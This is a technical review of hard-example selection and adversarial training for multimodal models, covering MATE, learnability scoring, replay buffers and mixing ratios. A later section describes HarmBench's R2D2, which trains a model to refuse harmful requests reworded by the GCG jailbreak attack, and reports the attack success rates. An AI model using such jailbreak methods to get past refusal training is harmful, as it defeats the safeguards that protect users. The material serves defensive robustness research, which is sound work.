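*Mutually Adversarial Self-Training with Evolving Data for Unified Multimodal Models* (Zhou, Gan and Wang, September 2026) provides the most direct test of hard selection in a unified multimodal model. Unlike UniGame, its method, MATE, trains both branches on hard cases and adds no perturber. The candidates are the model's ordinary outputs, so no perturbation budget applies and they are not adversarial examples in the strict sense.

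When the generation branch is the one in training, a round goes as follows:

1. The understanding branch writes four descriptions of a source image.
2. UnifiedReward, a separate frozen model, scores how well each description fits the source image, on a scale from 0 to 1. MATE admits those above 0.5. If none passes, it admits the best of the four anyway.
3. The generation branch draws eight images from each admitted description. UnifiedReward scores how well each image matches the description, and MATE adds a small bonus for similarity to the source image.
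4. MATE selects the description with the lowest mean reward.
5. The generation branch trains on the eight images that it has already drawn for that description.

Step 4 chooses

$$p^\star=\arg\min_{p\in\mathcal F}\;\frac{1}{8}\sum_{m=1}^{8}\big[R(\hat I_m,p)+0.1\,C(\hat I_m,I)\big]$$

where $\mathcal F$ is the set of admitted descriptions, $\hat I_m$ is the m-th image drawn from description p, R is the score from UnifiedReward, I is the source image, and C is the similarity between two images. For the understanding branch the roles are reversed: the generation branch draws four images from a source text, and the understanding branch describes each admitted image eight times.

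This is a top-k rule with k = 1, applied within each source, not across the whole pool. Every source contributes one case, however easy, so a single type of failure can't crowd out the others. The selected outputs become the sources for the opposite branch in the next epoch, replacing the whole pool each time, so MATE keeps no store of old examples to replay.

Zhou and colleagues trained Janus-Pro-1B for five epochs, starting from 5,000 texts and 5,000 images. Its GenEval score rose from 74.4 to 76.8 percent, and its score on DPG-Bench, which tests image generation from long, detailed prompts, rose from 82.1 to 83.8. The average over nine understanding benchmarks rose from 56.9 to 57.6. Two earlier self-training methods, UniRL and SUDER, retrained on the same model, reached only 75.2 and 74.3 on GenEval, and both lowered the understanding average.

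The ablations are more informative about selection. The generation average below is the mean of GenEval and DPG-Bench.

| Version | Generation average | Understanding average |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 78.3 | 56.9 |
| Hardest admitted candidate (MATE) | 80.3 | 57.6 |
| All admitted candidates | 80.6 | 57.5 |
| Fixed pools, hardest candidate | 79.9 | 57.6 to 57.8 |
| Fixed pools, best-handled candidate | 79.5 | 57.6 to 57.8 |
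| No admission threshold | 79.3 | 57.3 |

With fixed pools, training on the hardest candidate gives a score 0.4 points higher than training on the candidate the model handles best. The latter still achieves 1.2 of MATE's 2.0-point gain over the base model, so more than half of the improvement requires neither hard cases nor changing pools. The understanding gain did not depend on hard selection.

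Training on every admitted candidate did as well as training on only the hardest, or slightly better. The comparison is not quite even, because training on every candidate gives the model up to four groups of attempts per source instead of one. Still, MATE has to generate those attempts anyway to find the hardest candidate. Training on only the hardest saves some updates here, but the results provide no evidence that leaving out the easier candidates improves the model.

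Removing the admission threshold lowers the score by a full point, more than any other change in the table. In UniGame, too, the validity check contributed more than the buffer. In MATE, the bonus for resembling the source image makes the threshold a little more necessary, because a description that mentions a dog that isn't in the source image leads to drawings unlike that image, which lowers the mean reward and makes the description look harder. Without the bonus, the generation average was 80.5, so the bonus seems to contribute little.

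All of these figures come from single training runs on a small model, and Zhou and colleagues call the 0.4-point differences suggestive. They generated four images for each of GenEval's 553 prompts. At a score near 77 percent, chance in sampling the images alone can produce a standard error of up to 0.9 points. This error is halved in the average, to at most 0.45 points, which is about as large as the effect of hard selection.

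In another test, the model described each of 32 new images, redrew it from the description, and repeated the process. After eight rounds, the similarity to the original was 0.824 with MATE and 0.779 with the base model. This result is less independent than the benchmark scores because the similarity measure is closely related to the one in MATE's training reward. Zhou and colleagues also ran MATE on separate networks for generation and understanding. Generation improved by 2.1 points, but understanding fell by 0.9.

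MATE uses UnifiedReward both to check which candidates are valid and to score the attempts, a weakness that the threshold cannot fix. If UnifiedReward misjudges some kind of picture, such as crowded scenes, it may give low rewards to good drawings, and MATE will then select their descriptions as the hardest. The selection can therefore accumulate the reward model's errors, just as selecting examples by high loss can accumulate wrong labels. Checking validity with a different model would give some protection.

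### When every attempt fails

The hardest case is not always the most useful one, and in some kinds of reinforcement learning it is useless. MATE trains with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares attempts at the same input. If $r_m$ is the reward of attempt m, $\bar r$ the mean reward of the group and σ its standard deviation, the attempt's advantage is

$$A_m=\frac{r_m-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

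Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, one success in eight attempts gives a mean of 0.125 and a σ of 0.33, so the success gets an advantage of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. With eight failures, the model has no better attempt to learn from. Every reward equals the mean and σ is zero, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

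Such zero-variance groups quickly become common as cases get harder. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 66 percent chance (0.95⁸) of failing all eight attempts. At a success rate of 1 percent, the chance rises to 92 percent. Groups in which every attempt succeeds are equally uninformative, so with pass-or-fail rewards the most informative cases are those the model sometimes solves. Selecting cases by lowest mean reward moves the buffer away from these.

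UniGame does not have this problem because it trains on the correct answer, and cross-entropy gives a strong gradient even if the model would never have produced that answer itself. A hard example that is useless in GRPO can therefore still be valuable in supervised training.

MATE's rewards are graded, so exact ties are less likely. Zhou and colleagues leave a group out of the update when the standard deviation of its rewards is below 10⁻⁶, though the selected candidate still becomes a source in the next epoch. They note that DAPO, a reinforcement learning system for language models, also drops groups whose rewards don't vary, while other researchers adjust the advantages of such groups or give the model the same question again later.

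With such a low floor, eight bad images with rewards between 0.100 and 0.101 produce advantages as large as those of a group with real successes and failures, because division by σ puts all groups on the same scale. The update then depends on tiny differences that may be noise in the reward model. A higher floor, or a rule that selects the hardest candidate among those with at least one good attempt, would avoid this, but Zhou and colleagues did not test either.

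### Scoring by what the model can still learn

Learnability is an alternative to raw hardness. It subtracts the loss of a reference model from the loss of the model in training, the learner:

$$s(x,y)=L_{\text{learner}}(x,y)-L_{\text{reference}}(x,y)$$

In the UniGame example, candidate 9 had a loss of 3.00, and candidate 10, whose image perhaps no longer fitted the question, had a loss of 4.61. Suppose a reference model has losses of 0.40 and 4.40 on the same candidates. Subtracting these from the learner's losses gives learnability scores of 2.60 and 0.21, so candidate 9 now ranks higher. An example scores high only if the learner's loss is high and the reference model's loss is low, which shows that the answer can be found. Easy examples also score near zero, because the learner's loss on them is already low.

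Mindermann and colleagues derived this score in their method, RHO-LOSS. They wanted to find the training example that would most reduce the loss on a held-out set, but training on each candidate to find out would cost far too much. Bayes' rule gives a shortcut:

$$\log p(y_{\text{ho}}\mid x_{\text{ho}};D\cup\{(x,y)\})=L[y\mid x;D]-L[y\mid x;D,D_{\text{ho}}]+\text{constant}$$

Here D is the data seen so far, $D_{\text{ho}}$ is the held-out set with inputs $x_{\text{ho}}$ and labels $y_{\text{ho}}$, and L is the loss after training on the data listed behind the semicolon. The left side measures how well the model would predict the held-out labels after learning the candidate, and the right side measures how much the held-out set would help it predict the candidate's label. The two match because the candidate and the held-out set carry the same amount of information about each other. The held-out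 set doesn't help to predict a random label, so learning that label can't help to predict the held-out labels.

In practice, RHO-LOSS replaces the last loss with that of a small model trained once on only the held-out data. This approximation is rough, and its ranking correlated at only 0.51 with that of the most faithful version Mindermann and colleagues could compute. With 10 percent of labels wrong, RHO-LOSS still reached 91 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 60 percent on CIFAR-100, where high-loss selection had ended at 28 and 4 percent. On Clothing-1M, a million clothing photographs with labels collected from the web, it reached 72 percent, against 70 for random selection and 65 for high-loss selection, even though the small model was only 62 percent accurate.

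The score also lowers the priority of outliers, meaning valid but unusual inputs. The reference model was trained on few similar inputs, so its loss on them is high and their learnability is low. This is an advantage for ordinary accuracy but less clearly one for a hard-example buffer, because the model may need a defence against rare kinds of input.

*Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) applied the score to reinforcement learning. The main computational burden is the reference model. *No Train No Gain* (2023) lists three sources of extra computation: training that model, running it once over the whole training set, and running the learner over every candidate batch. A variant that *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) describes for language models needs even more computation, because it first trains the full model on all the data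 and uses the result as the reference.

### Learnability in image-text training

In contrastive training, the difficulty of an image-caption pair depends on what else is in the batch. Evans, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2024) therefore score whole batches in *Data curation via joint example selection further accelerates multimodal learning*. Their method, JEST, builds a batch of 32,768 pairs in 16 chunks, favouring pairs with high learnability given those already chosen. This finds hard negatives that the reference model can tell apart and avoids many that are hard only because a caption is wrong.

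JEST matched ordinary training on 3 billion examples after 2 billion when it discarded half of the candidates, and after 0.67 billion when it discarded 90 percent. Evans and colleagues also tried selecting the examples with the highest loss. The gains were smaller, and performance fell faster as they discarded more data. That agrees with the contamination calculation, in which a stricter hardness test raises the share of invalid examples.

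Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) support the finding for web data in *Differential-informed Sample Selection Accelerates Multimodal Contrastive Learning*. They trained CLIP models on three million image-caption pairs, some of them mismatched, and found that selecting either the largest or the smallest losses could do worse than random selection. Their own score, which needs no outside reference, is the similarity an earlier checkpoint gave a pair minus the similarity the current model gives it. The similarity of mismatched pairs rises as the model memorises them, so they score low, while correct pairs that the model is starting to forget score high. The method matched training on the full data with 70 percent fewer iterations.

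Learnability has also been used to train widely used models. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) used it to select data in the last stage of training their two smallest image-text encoders. A larger SigLIP 2 model served as the reference, and each step used 32,000 pairs chosen from 64,000 candidates, or from about 128,000 for the smallest encoder. They took the method from *Active Data Curation Effectively Distills Large-Scale Multimodal Models* (2024), where it outperformed standard distillation, in which a small model learns to copy a large one's outputs. The SigLIP 2 encoders beat their predecessors, but many other parts of the training had also changed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of selection.

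Wei, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Model Steering*, kept every example and used learnability as a weight instead of a cut-off. In the general form of their method, the weight of example i is

$$w_i=\frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j\exp(s_j/T)}$$

where $s_i$ is its learnability and T is a temperature. The two candidates with scores of 2.60 and 0.21 get weights in a ratio of about 11 to 1 at T = 1, but less than 2 to 1 at T = 4. As T falls, the rule approaches keeping only the top example; as it rises, it approaches equal treatment. A buffer could draw its entries with such weights and avoid a sharp threshold altogether.

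Wei and colleagues also proved a bound on the learner's expected error on new data. The bound tightens as the difference between the reference's losses and the best possible model's losses varies less across examples. A good reference has high losses on the same examples as the best model, so subtracting its losses cancels much of the variation that no training could remove. Using an older CLIP as the reference, they trained a new model that classified 68.8 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly without being trained on that task, compared with 67.8 percent for standard training on the same data. The reference itself scored 63.3 percent, so a reference can help even when it is weaker than the model it guides.

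A difference between losses can also measure something other than learnability, such as how much a question depends on the image. *OnceSelect* (2026) compares several selection methods for multimodal instruction data, including VisNec, which subtracts the model's loss with the image from its loss without it. A high score means that the question depends on the image. In a buffer, this score could separate failures of vision from questions that the model gets wrong with or without the image.

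All of these studies scored ordinary training data. Scoring attacks requires more care in choosing the reference model. If an altered image fools both the reference and the learner, both losses are high, the score is near zero, and the buffer rejects a genuine weakness as though it were a broken example. A reference with a different image encoder, or one that has already had adversarial training, would be less likely to fail on the same image. Kazoom and colleagues apply a stricter version of this idea to text by requiring three other models to label a candidate as intended. JEST can compute the reference losses for a fixed dataset once, which reduces the computation per step from about four times that of ordinary training to 2.3 times when it discards 80 percent of the data. This saving is unavailable for new attacks, because an image that UniGame has just decoded needs a fresh pass through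 the reference, although that pass should take much less computation than decoding the image did.

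## Mixing hard examples into clean batches

Once the buffer holds some images, one setting determines how many go into each batch and another determines how much their loss counts. Depending on the loss weight, many hard examples may barely affect the update, or a single one may dominate it. The phrase "adversarial ratio" can refer to either setting, but Su and colleagues use it for the ratio between their two learning rates.

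### Count and weight

UniGame's loss, $L_{\text{clean}}+\beta L_{\text{buffer}}$, averages each term over its own examples, so the buffer's share of the nominal weight is β/(1 + β) however many stored images the batch contains. At β = 0.5, that share is one third, split equally among the buffer images. In a batch with eight clean examples, each clean example has 1/12 of the total weight. Two buffer images would have 1/6 each, twice as much as a clean example, and eight would have 1/24 each. When a batch contains few buffer images, one with a wrong answer attached can noticeably distort an update.

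Other programs weight each example individually and average over the whole batch. If a hard example counts λ times as much as a clean one, and the batch has n clean and k hard examples, the hard examples' share of the total weight is λk/(n + λk), which depends on both λ and the mix of examples. If someone reimplementing UniGame mistook β = 0.5 for a per-example weight, the buffer would get one ninth of the weight instead of one third in a batch of eight clean images and two hard ones.

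The number of buffer images per step also affects how often each one is repeated. With eight clean examples per step, 16,000 steps use 128,000 clean examples, less than one pass through VQAv2's training questions. Two buffer images per step would mean 32,000 draws from at most 50 places, or an average of at least 640 draws per place. Unless new images replace old ones quickly, the model trains on each stored image far more often than on any clean one.

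### Does half of the gradient come from hard cases?

Su and colleagues put the hard examples' share of the gradient at roughly half, although the nominal weight is only a third. If the average gradient has length $g_c$ on clean examples and $g_b$ on buffer examples, the buffer's share is

$$\frac{\beta g_b}{g_c+\beta g_b}$$

At β = 0.5 this equals one half only if buffer gradients are twice as long as clean ones. (The formula compares lengths and ignores direction, although gradients that point different ways partly cancel.)

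A factor of two is plausible. For cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the model's raw score for the correct answer has size 1 − p, where p is the probability of that answer. In the invented mining step, the three stored images had probabilities of 0.25, 0.12 and 0.05, so their average gradient size is 0.86. A clean example with a loss of 0.30 has a probability of 0.74 and a gradient size of 0.26. The ratio is 3.3, which makes the buffer's share 62 percent. The losses differ by a factor of seven, but the gradients differ by less because 1 − p can't exceed 1. Once the model gives the correct answers for the stored images a probability of 0.5, the buffer's share falls to 49 percent.

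"Roughly half" is a reasonable estimate, but β alone does not determine it. If the buffer's gradients were 3.3 times as long as the clean batch's, the buffer's share would be half at β = 0.3 and 77 percent at β = 1.0. Real gradients also depend on the rest of the network, so testing this properly would require recording the two lengths separately during training.

### Kurakin's batches of 32

The best-known experiment on the count is ten years old. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained Inception v3, an image classifier, on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. In each batch of m = 32 images, they replaced k clean images with attacked versions. The attack took a single step towards the class that the model considered least likely, with a budget that varied from image to image up to 16/255. Their loss controls count and weight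 independently:

$$\frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\Big(\sum_{\text{clean}}L+\lambda\sum_{\text{adversarial}}L\Big)$$

With λ = 0.3 and k = 16, half of the images were adversarial but carried only 23 percent of the weight, which corresponds to β = 0.3 in UniGame's formula. The weight shares below assume that λ stayed at 0.3.

| Adversarial images in batch | Share of weight (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy at 2/255 (%) | Accuracy at 8/255 (%) | Accuracy at 16/255 (%) |
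|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 78.2 | 31.5 | 27.8 | 29.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 78.3 | 71.7 | 69.4 | 65.8 |
| 8 | 9 | 78.1 | 73.2 | 72.6 | 70.5 |
| 16 | 23 | 77.6 | 73.8 | 76.1 | 75.4 |
| 24 | 47 | 77.1 | 73.0 | 76.2 | 76.0 |
| 32 | 100 | 76.3 | 73.4 | 75.9 | 75.8 |

Kurakin and colleagues settled on 16 adversarial images per batch as a reasonable trade-off. Increasing the number to 32 lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points and changed accuracy under attack by at most 0.4 points in either direction. Most of the gain came from the first four adversarial images, which raised accuracy under attack at 8/255 by more than 40 points without lowering clean accuracy.

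However, this defence was weak. When the attack took many small steps instead of one, a network trained this way fell to 3.0 percent accuracy at 8/255. A few examples may be enough to teach resistance to a simple, predictable attack but not to a stronger one. The attacked images were also ordinary training images, not selected for hardness, so 16 out of 32 is not a rule for buffers. Because λ was fixed, a higher count always meant a higher weight, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

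Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Training without Perturbing All Examples*, changed only the weight of the attacked images. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-100 and attacked only images from 10 of the 100 classes. Then they froze the network's features, trained a new classifier on top for CIFAR-10, and measured its robust accuracy. This was 8 percent when every image had the same weight, and 30 percent when the attacked images counted nine times as much, which gave attacked and unattacked images equal total weight. A higher weight improved the CIFAR-10 result further, but it lowered both clean and robust accuracy on the CIFAR-100 classes that were not attacked in training.

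Once enough training images were attacked, attacking more of them made less difference. Attacking a fixed half gave nearly the same robust accuracy as attacking all of them, and a random half did about as well as the hardest half.

### AdvProp and separate statistics

Mixing clean and adversarial images in a batch also causes a problem in networks with batch normalisation. A batch normalisation layer subtracts the mean of its inputs over the batch, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset. It also keeps running averages of the batch statistics for use at test time. If the layer's inputs have a different mean and spread for adversarial images than for clean ones, the combined statistics describe neither group well.

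Xie, Tan and colleagues addressed this with AdvProp in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019). Each clean batch and its adversarial counterpart pass through the same network but use separate batch normalisation layers. The two losses have equal weight, so β is 1. At test time, the network runs without the adversarial normalisation layers. The table shows clean accuracy on ImageNet with an attack budget of 4/255.

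| Network | Clean training (%) | Plain mixture (%) | AdvProp (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 73.5 | 77.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0 | 77.0 | 79.8 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 85.2 |

For the ResNets, the plain mixture gave lower accuracy than clean training, while separate layers gave higher accuracy. For the large EfficientNet-B7, the plain mixture was already better than clean training, and separation added only 0.1 points, compared with 0.9 for the smallest EfficientNet. Xie and colleagues suggest that larger networks can represent clean and adversarial images together. Separation still helped B7 on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult unaltered photographs, where accuracy was 37.7 percent after clean training, 40.4 with the plain mixture and 44.7 with AdvProp.

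Smaller networks did better with weaker attacks. EfficientNet-B0 reached 77.6 percent with a budget of 1/255 and 77.1 percent with 4/255. The best mixture therefore depends on the model's capacity and how far the attacked images are from clean ones, as well as the ratio.

### Transformers need separate parameters, not separate statistics

The original reason for AdvProp does not apply to most multimodal models. Transformers normally use layer normalisation, which computes its statistics within each example, so adversarial examples in the batch can't distort the statistics of clean ones.

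Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, showed that separation can also help by giving clean and adversarial images some trainable parameters of their own. They trained a ResNet-50 in which the two kinds of image shared batch statistics but had separate scales and offsets, and it matched AdvProp. When the two kinds shared everything, robust accuracy fell to almost zero by the end of training, even with layer normalisation.

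Very few extra parameters were enough to handle clean and adversarial images separately. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them together with a classification token, a learned vector. Rebuffi and colleagues gave an 86-million-parameter transformer one token for clean images and another for adversarial ones, which added 768 parameters. They measured robust accuracy with a 40-step PGD attack with a perturbation limit of 4/255.

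| Training on ImageNet | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 82.6 | 0 |
| Adversarial images only | 76.9 | 56.2 |
| Equal mixture, everything shared | 82.4 | 0 |
| Equal mixture, tested with clean token | 83.6 | 0.01 |
| Equal mixture, tested with adversarial token | 77.7 | 49.9 |

The third row is the most relevant to hard-example buffers. Half of the loss came from attacked images, yet the finished model had no measurable defence against PGD. UniGame also trains one shared set of adapters on clean and attacked images. It may not fail in the same way, because it starts from a trained model and uses a different kind of attack, but this result makes its lack of a PGD test more important. A second set of LoRA adapters for buffer examples would be the closest equivalent to the second token.

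With separate tokens, a user has to choose which to use at test time, but rarely knows whether an image has been attacked. Rebuffi and colleagues could blend the two tokens to trade clean accuracy smoothly for robust accuracy. They also varied the weights on clean and adversarial images in steps of 0.1. Shifting weight to adversarial images improved both clean accuracy with the clean token and robust accuracy with the adversarial token until adversarial images had 60 percent of the weight, where the scores were 83.8 and 52.2 percent. Beyond that point, robust accuracy rose further but clean accuracy fell. This share corresponds to β = 1.5, above the range of 0.3 to 1.0 that Su and colleagues describe as stable. However, the best weight may be lower when clean and hard examples share all their parameters.

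Sharing everything between clean and adversarial images can also improve clean accuracy if the attack is mild. *RobustART* (2021) mixed the two one to one, with perturbations limited to only 0.5/255 for its vision transformer. The mix raised clean accuracy in transformers and lowered it in convolutional networks.

### Drawing entries from the buffer

Su and colleagues don't specify whether UniGame draws stored images at random or favours the hardest. The standard scheme for favouring some entries comes from reinforcement learning. In *Prioritized Experience Replay*, Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015) trained agents to play Atari games using a memory of past moves and their results. Each entry's priority was its temporal-difference error, the gap between the value the agent had predicted and the value implied by what happened next. A hard-example buffer can use the hardness score as the priority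 instead.

Entry i has priority $p_i$, and the program draws it with probability

$$P(i)=\frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j p_j^{\alpha}}$$

At α = 0, all entries are equally likely to be drawn. As α grows, the draws concentrate on the entry with the highest priority. The table shows this for a buffer of four entries with invented losses.

| Loss | α = 0 | α = 0.6 | α = 1 | α = 3 | Corrective weight at α = 0.6 |
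|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 25% | 42% | 53% | 87.5% | 0.29 |
| 2.0 | 25% | 28% | 27% | 10.9% | 0.44 |
| 1.0 | 25% | 18% | 13% | 1.4% | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 12% | 7% | 0.2% | 1.00 |

Schaul and colleagues give three reasons not to replay only the hardest entry. The program updates an entry's priority only when it replays that entry, so one with a low initial error might never be replayed. Random noise can make an entry look important. Repeated training on a small group of entries also encourages overfitting. The formula avoids the first problem in principle because every stored entry keeps some chance of selection, though at α = 3 the easiest of the four would come up about once in 585 draws.

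They also tested priorities based on rank, with $p_i$ = 1/rank, which limits the influence of extreme scores. Suppose the first entry's loss were 40 instead of 4 because its image no longer matched its answer. At α = 1, loss-based priorities would give it 92 percent of the draws, while rank-based priorities would leave it at 48 percent. Ranking reduces an invalid example's share of the batch but does not remove it.

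Uneven sampling changes the average that training minimises. Importance weights correct for this by multiplying each drawn example's loss by

$$w_i=\left(\frac{1}{N\,P(i)}\right)^{b}$$

where N is the number of entries and b sets the strength of the correction. The program divides all weights by the largest one so that none exceeds 1. The last column of the table shows the result for b = 1, which is full correction. The hardest entry comes up 3.5 times as often as the easiest, but each time it counts only 0.29 times as much, so on average they contribute equally. With b = 0.4, the hardest entry's expected share of the total weight is 35 percent, between the 25 percent of uniform sampling and the 42 percent without correction.

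In reinforcement learning, this bias is a side effect, but a hard-example buffer is meant to emphasise hard cases, so full correction would cancel the emphasis that the sampling adds. Hard entries would still appear more often, but with smaller steps, which can make training steadier. The correction also applies only within the buffer, so it can't restore the easy examples that the hardness threshold rejected, and it leaves β unchanged.

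Schaul and colleagues found that α = 0.6 with b starting at 0.4 worked best for error-based priorities, and α = 0.7 with b starting at 0.5 for ranks. They raised b to 1 over the course of training because bias matters most near the end. They also cut the learning rate to a quarter because high-error entries produced larger gradients. Their agent beat one using uniform replay on 41 of 49 games. These values are only a starting point for image questions. In 2026, *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* applied the same formulas to language and vision-language models, but still for reinforcement learning rather than adversarial examples.

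### Ratios in recent multimodal and text models

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to vary the ratio of clean to adversarial examples in a multimodal model and report accuracy at each setting. The closest evidence comes from Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), who fine-tuned LLaVA only on attacked images in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. With the standard CLIP encoder, both clean accuracy and robustness fell. With an encoder that had already had large-scale adversarial training on image-text pairs, robustness improved and clean accuracy fell only slightly. The effect of training only on attacked images thus depended heavily on the starting encoder, and a ratio that works for one encoder may fail for another. Malik and colleagues did not test whether adding clean examples would have prevented the declines with the standard encoder.

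Contrastive training complicates the count further, because every example also serves as a negative for the others. Adding buffer examples to a batch would therefore change the loss of every clean example in it, even if the buffer's own weight stayed the same. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), a study of adversarial fine-tuning for CLIP, found that batches smaller than 256 gave poor clean and robust accuracy. Batches of 512 and 1,024 raised clean accuracy but reduced the gain in robustness.

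*Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (2026) compared mixing ratios directly on text, fine-tuning ELECTRA-small, a language model with 14 million parameters, on five mixtures from 10 to 50 percent adversarial data. The adversarial test, AddSent, adds a misleading sentence to the passage that contains the answer. The share of exactly correct answers on AddSent rose by 10.8 points with 10 percent adversarial data and by 12.6 points, to 66.6 percent, with 20 percent. Going from 10 to 20 percent added only 1.8 points on AddSent and lowered the score on ordinary questions from 63.5 to 62.9 percent. Performance dropped sharply beyond 20 percent. The paper attributes this drop to the model's small size, but that would more easily explain a loss on ordinary questions than a lower score on AddSent, and the paper does not report the full comparison on a larger model.

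*MixAT* (2025) trains language models to refuse harmful requests. Too many disguised requests in the training mixture could make a model less robust to plain ones, so unaltered examples can be necessary for the defence as well as for ordinary accuracy.

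## Refreshing the buffer and the forgetting of earlier attacks

A buffer's contents go out of date as the model trains on them. An image that fooled the model at step 1,000 may be useless for training at step 5,000. Replacing such images quickly keeps the buffer hard, but it also removes examples that help the model retain defenses it has only just learned.

As a made-up example, suppose a buffer with room for four images is full when a new candidate arrives with a loss of 1.80.

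| Stored question | Loss when stored | Loss now |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 4.20 | 0.10 |
| Position | 3.00 | 2.60 |
| Colour | 2.40 | 0.40 |
| Reading text | 1.90 | 1.70 |

Eviction by rank, which UniGame's buffer of 50 seems to use, compares the candidate with the stored losses. All four are above 1.80, so the program rejects the candidate and keeps two images that the model now handles well. Re-scoring the stored images corrects this. It takes one forward pass per image, which for 50 images is far less work than decoding new ones. The counting image then ranks last and the candidate replaces it, which removes the only counting question from the buffer. If later updates damage the model's counting, nothing will correct it until an attack happens to find the weakness again.

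Other rules don't rank the entries. A program can reset a random share of them, rebuild the whole buffer every epoch, as MATE does with its pools, or keep no buffer and train an attacker that supplies new examples at every step.

### A fixed set of 247 memes

*Understanding and Measuring Robustness of Multimodal Learning* (Vishwamitra, Hu and colleagues, 2021) describes an early multimodal experiment with a fixed set of adversarial examples. The model, MMBT, classifies memes as hateful or harmless from the picture and the caption together. The attack removes small parts of the picture, the caption or both to break the link between them. It succeeded on 83 percent of memes and changed 5.7 percent of the input on average. The team added 247 of these examples to the original data and retrained the model from scratch. The new model classified nearly all 247 correctly but was still vulnerable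 to newly made ones.

Vishwamitra and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and give no attack success rate after training, so the 247 examples may have helped a little. The result is still a reason to be careful with eviction rules, because a low loss on a stored example can mean either that the model has learned a defence or that it has memorised the example. Re-scoring can't distinguish the two, but testing the model on new attacks of the same kind on other images can.

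### R2D2 attacks its old cases again

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, kept old cases in the pool but made them hard again before each use. Their method, R2D2, trains a text-only language model to refuse harmful requests. The pool has 180 test cases, each consisting of a prompt x and a harmful reply t that the model should not give. An attack called GCG changes the wording of the prompt step by step to make t more probable. Training repeats this cycle:

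1. The program draws 8 cases at random from the pool.
2. GCG takes five steps on each prompt against the current model, and the new wording replaces the old one in the pool.
3. The model trains on these prompts and on ordinary conversations.
4. After every 50 updates, the program resets a random 20 percent of the pool, so GCG has to start over on those 36 cases.

The training loss has three parts:

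$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\big(1-f_\theta(t\mid x)\big)-\log f_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}}\mid x)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to a reply. The first term falls as the harmful reply becomes less probable, and the second falls as a fixed refusal becomes more probable. The third is an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the UltraChat conversations, which helps keep the model useful. The first term is 2.3 when the harmful reply has a probability of 0.9, but only 0.01 when that probability is 0.01. A case that the model has learned to refuse therefore contributes almost nothing until GCG makes it effective again.

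Reusing cases also saves much computation. Building one case from scratch with GCG takes about 20 minutes on an A100 GPU for a model of this size. Building all 4,000 cases in the run (500 updates with eight cases each) this way would have taken more than 1,300 GPU-hours, while the whole run took 128. On average, a case is used 2.2 times between two resets and receives 11 GCG steps. About 13 percent of the original cases (0.8⁹) are never reset during the run.

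The resets are meant to keep the attacks diverse, since a search that always continues from its last result may stay close to the same wording. But GCG overwrites each prompt, so the pool keeps the harmful requests and loses the earlier attacks on them. If the model forgets how to refuse an old wording, that wording is no longer in the pool for it to train on. R2D2 resembles a hard-example buffer but does not directly test one, because it draws its cases at random rather than by hardness.

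GCG succeeded in 5.9 percent of attempts against the finished model, compared with 31.8 percent against Llama 2 7B Chat. The model also resisted every attack better than Zephyr 7B, a similar model trained without R2D2. The gains were smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR and TAP, which use a language model to write the prompts. Averaged over all attacks, two Llama 2 models were still harder to break. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge, the R2D2 model scored 6.0, against 6.5 for a Mistral model built on the same base. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that training may need several different attacks. Constantly refreshing the examples with a single attack does not necessarily help the model resist a wider range of attacks. Because they compared finished models, it is unclear how much the resets contributed.

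### AOT builds a new set each round

In *Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models*, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the training set in every round. Their method, AOT, uses an image-editing model to attack Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. The edits can be plainly visible, such as an added object or a missing bag, so AOT does not limit them to a small perturbation budget as PGD does.

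The attacker trains first in each of three rounds. An edit earns no reward if it damages an object that the question mentions. It earns 0.2 if those objects stay intact, and 1.0 if the defender also answers wrongly twice. To detect damage, the program compares the region around each object before and after the edit using SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images. A region counts as damaged if its score is below 0.3, a lenient limit.

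The trained attacker then edits clean images, and the defender from the previous round answers each edited image ten times with random sampling. The program keeps an image only if three to seven of the ten answers are correct. The defender trains on these images by reinforcement learning, and the next round begins with a new set. (The paper is inconsistent about where the set comes from. One passage uses the round's 300 clean examples and another uses all of them.)

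This selection rule largely avoids groups in which every attempt fails. Even at a success rate of 30 percent, only 6 percent of groups of eight attempts would have no successes. The benchmarks below test perception of fine detail, and the clean control trains on unedited images.

| Training | VStar (%) | HRBench-4K (%) | HRBench-8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.0 | 64.1 | 64.9 |
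| Clean images | 74.8 | 71.8 | 70.6 |
| AOT, round 1 | 75.6 | 71.4 | 69.4 |
| AOT, round 2 | 77.3 | 72.0 | 69.9 |
| AOT, round 3 | 80.3 | 72.4 | 71.5 |

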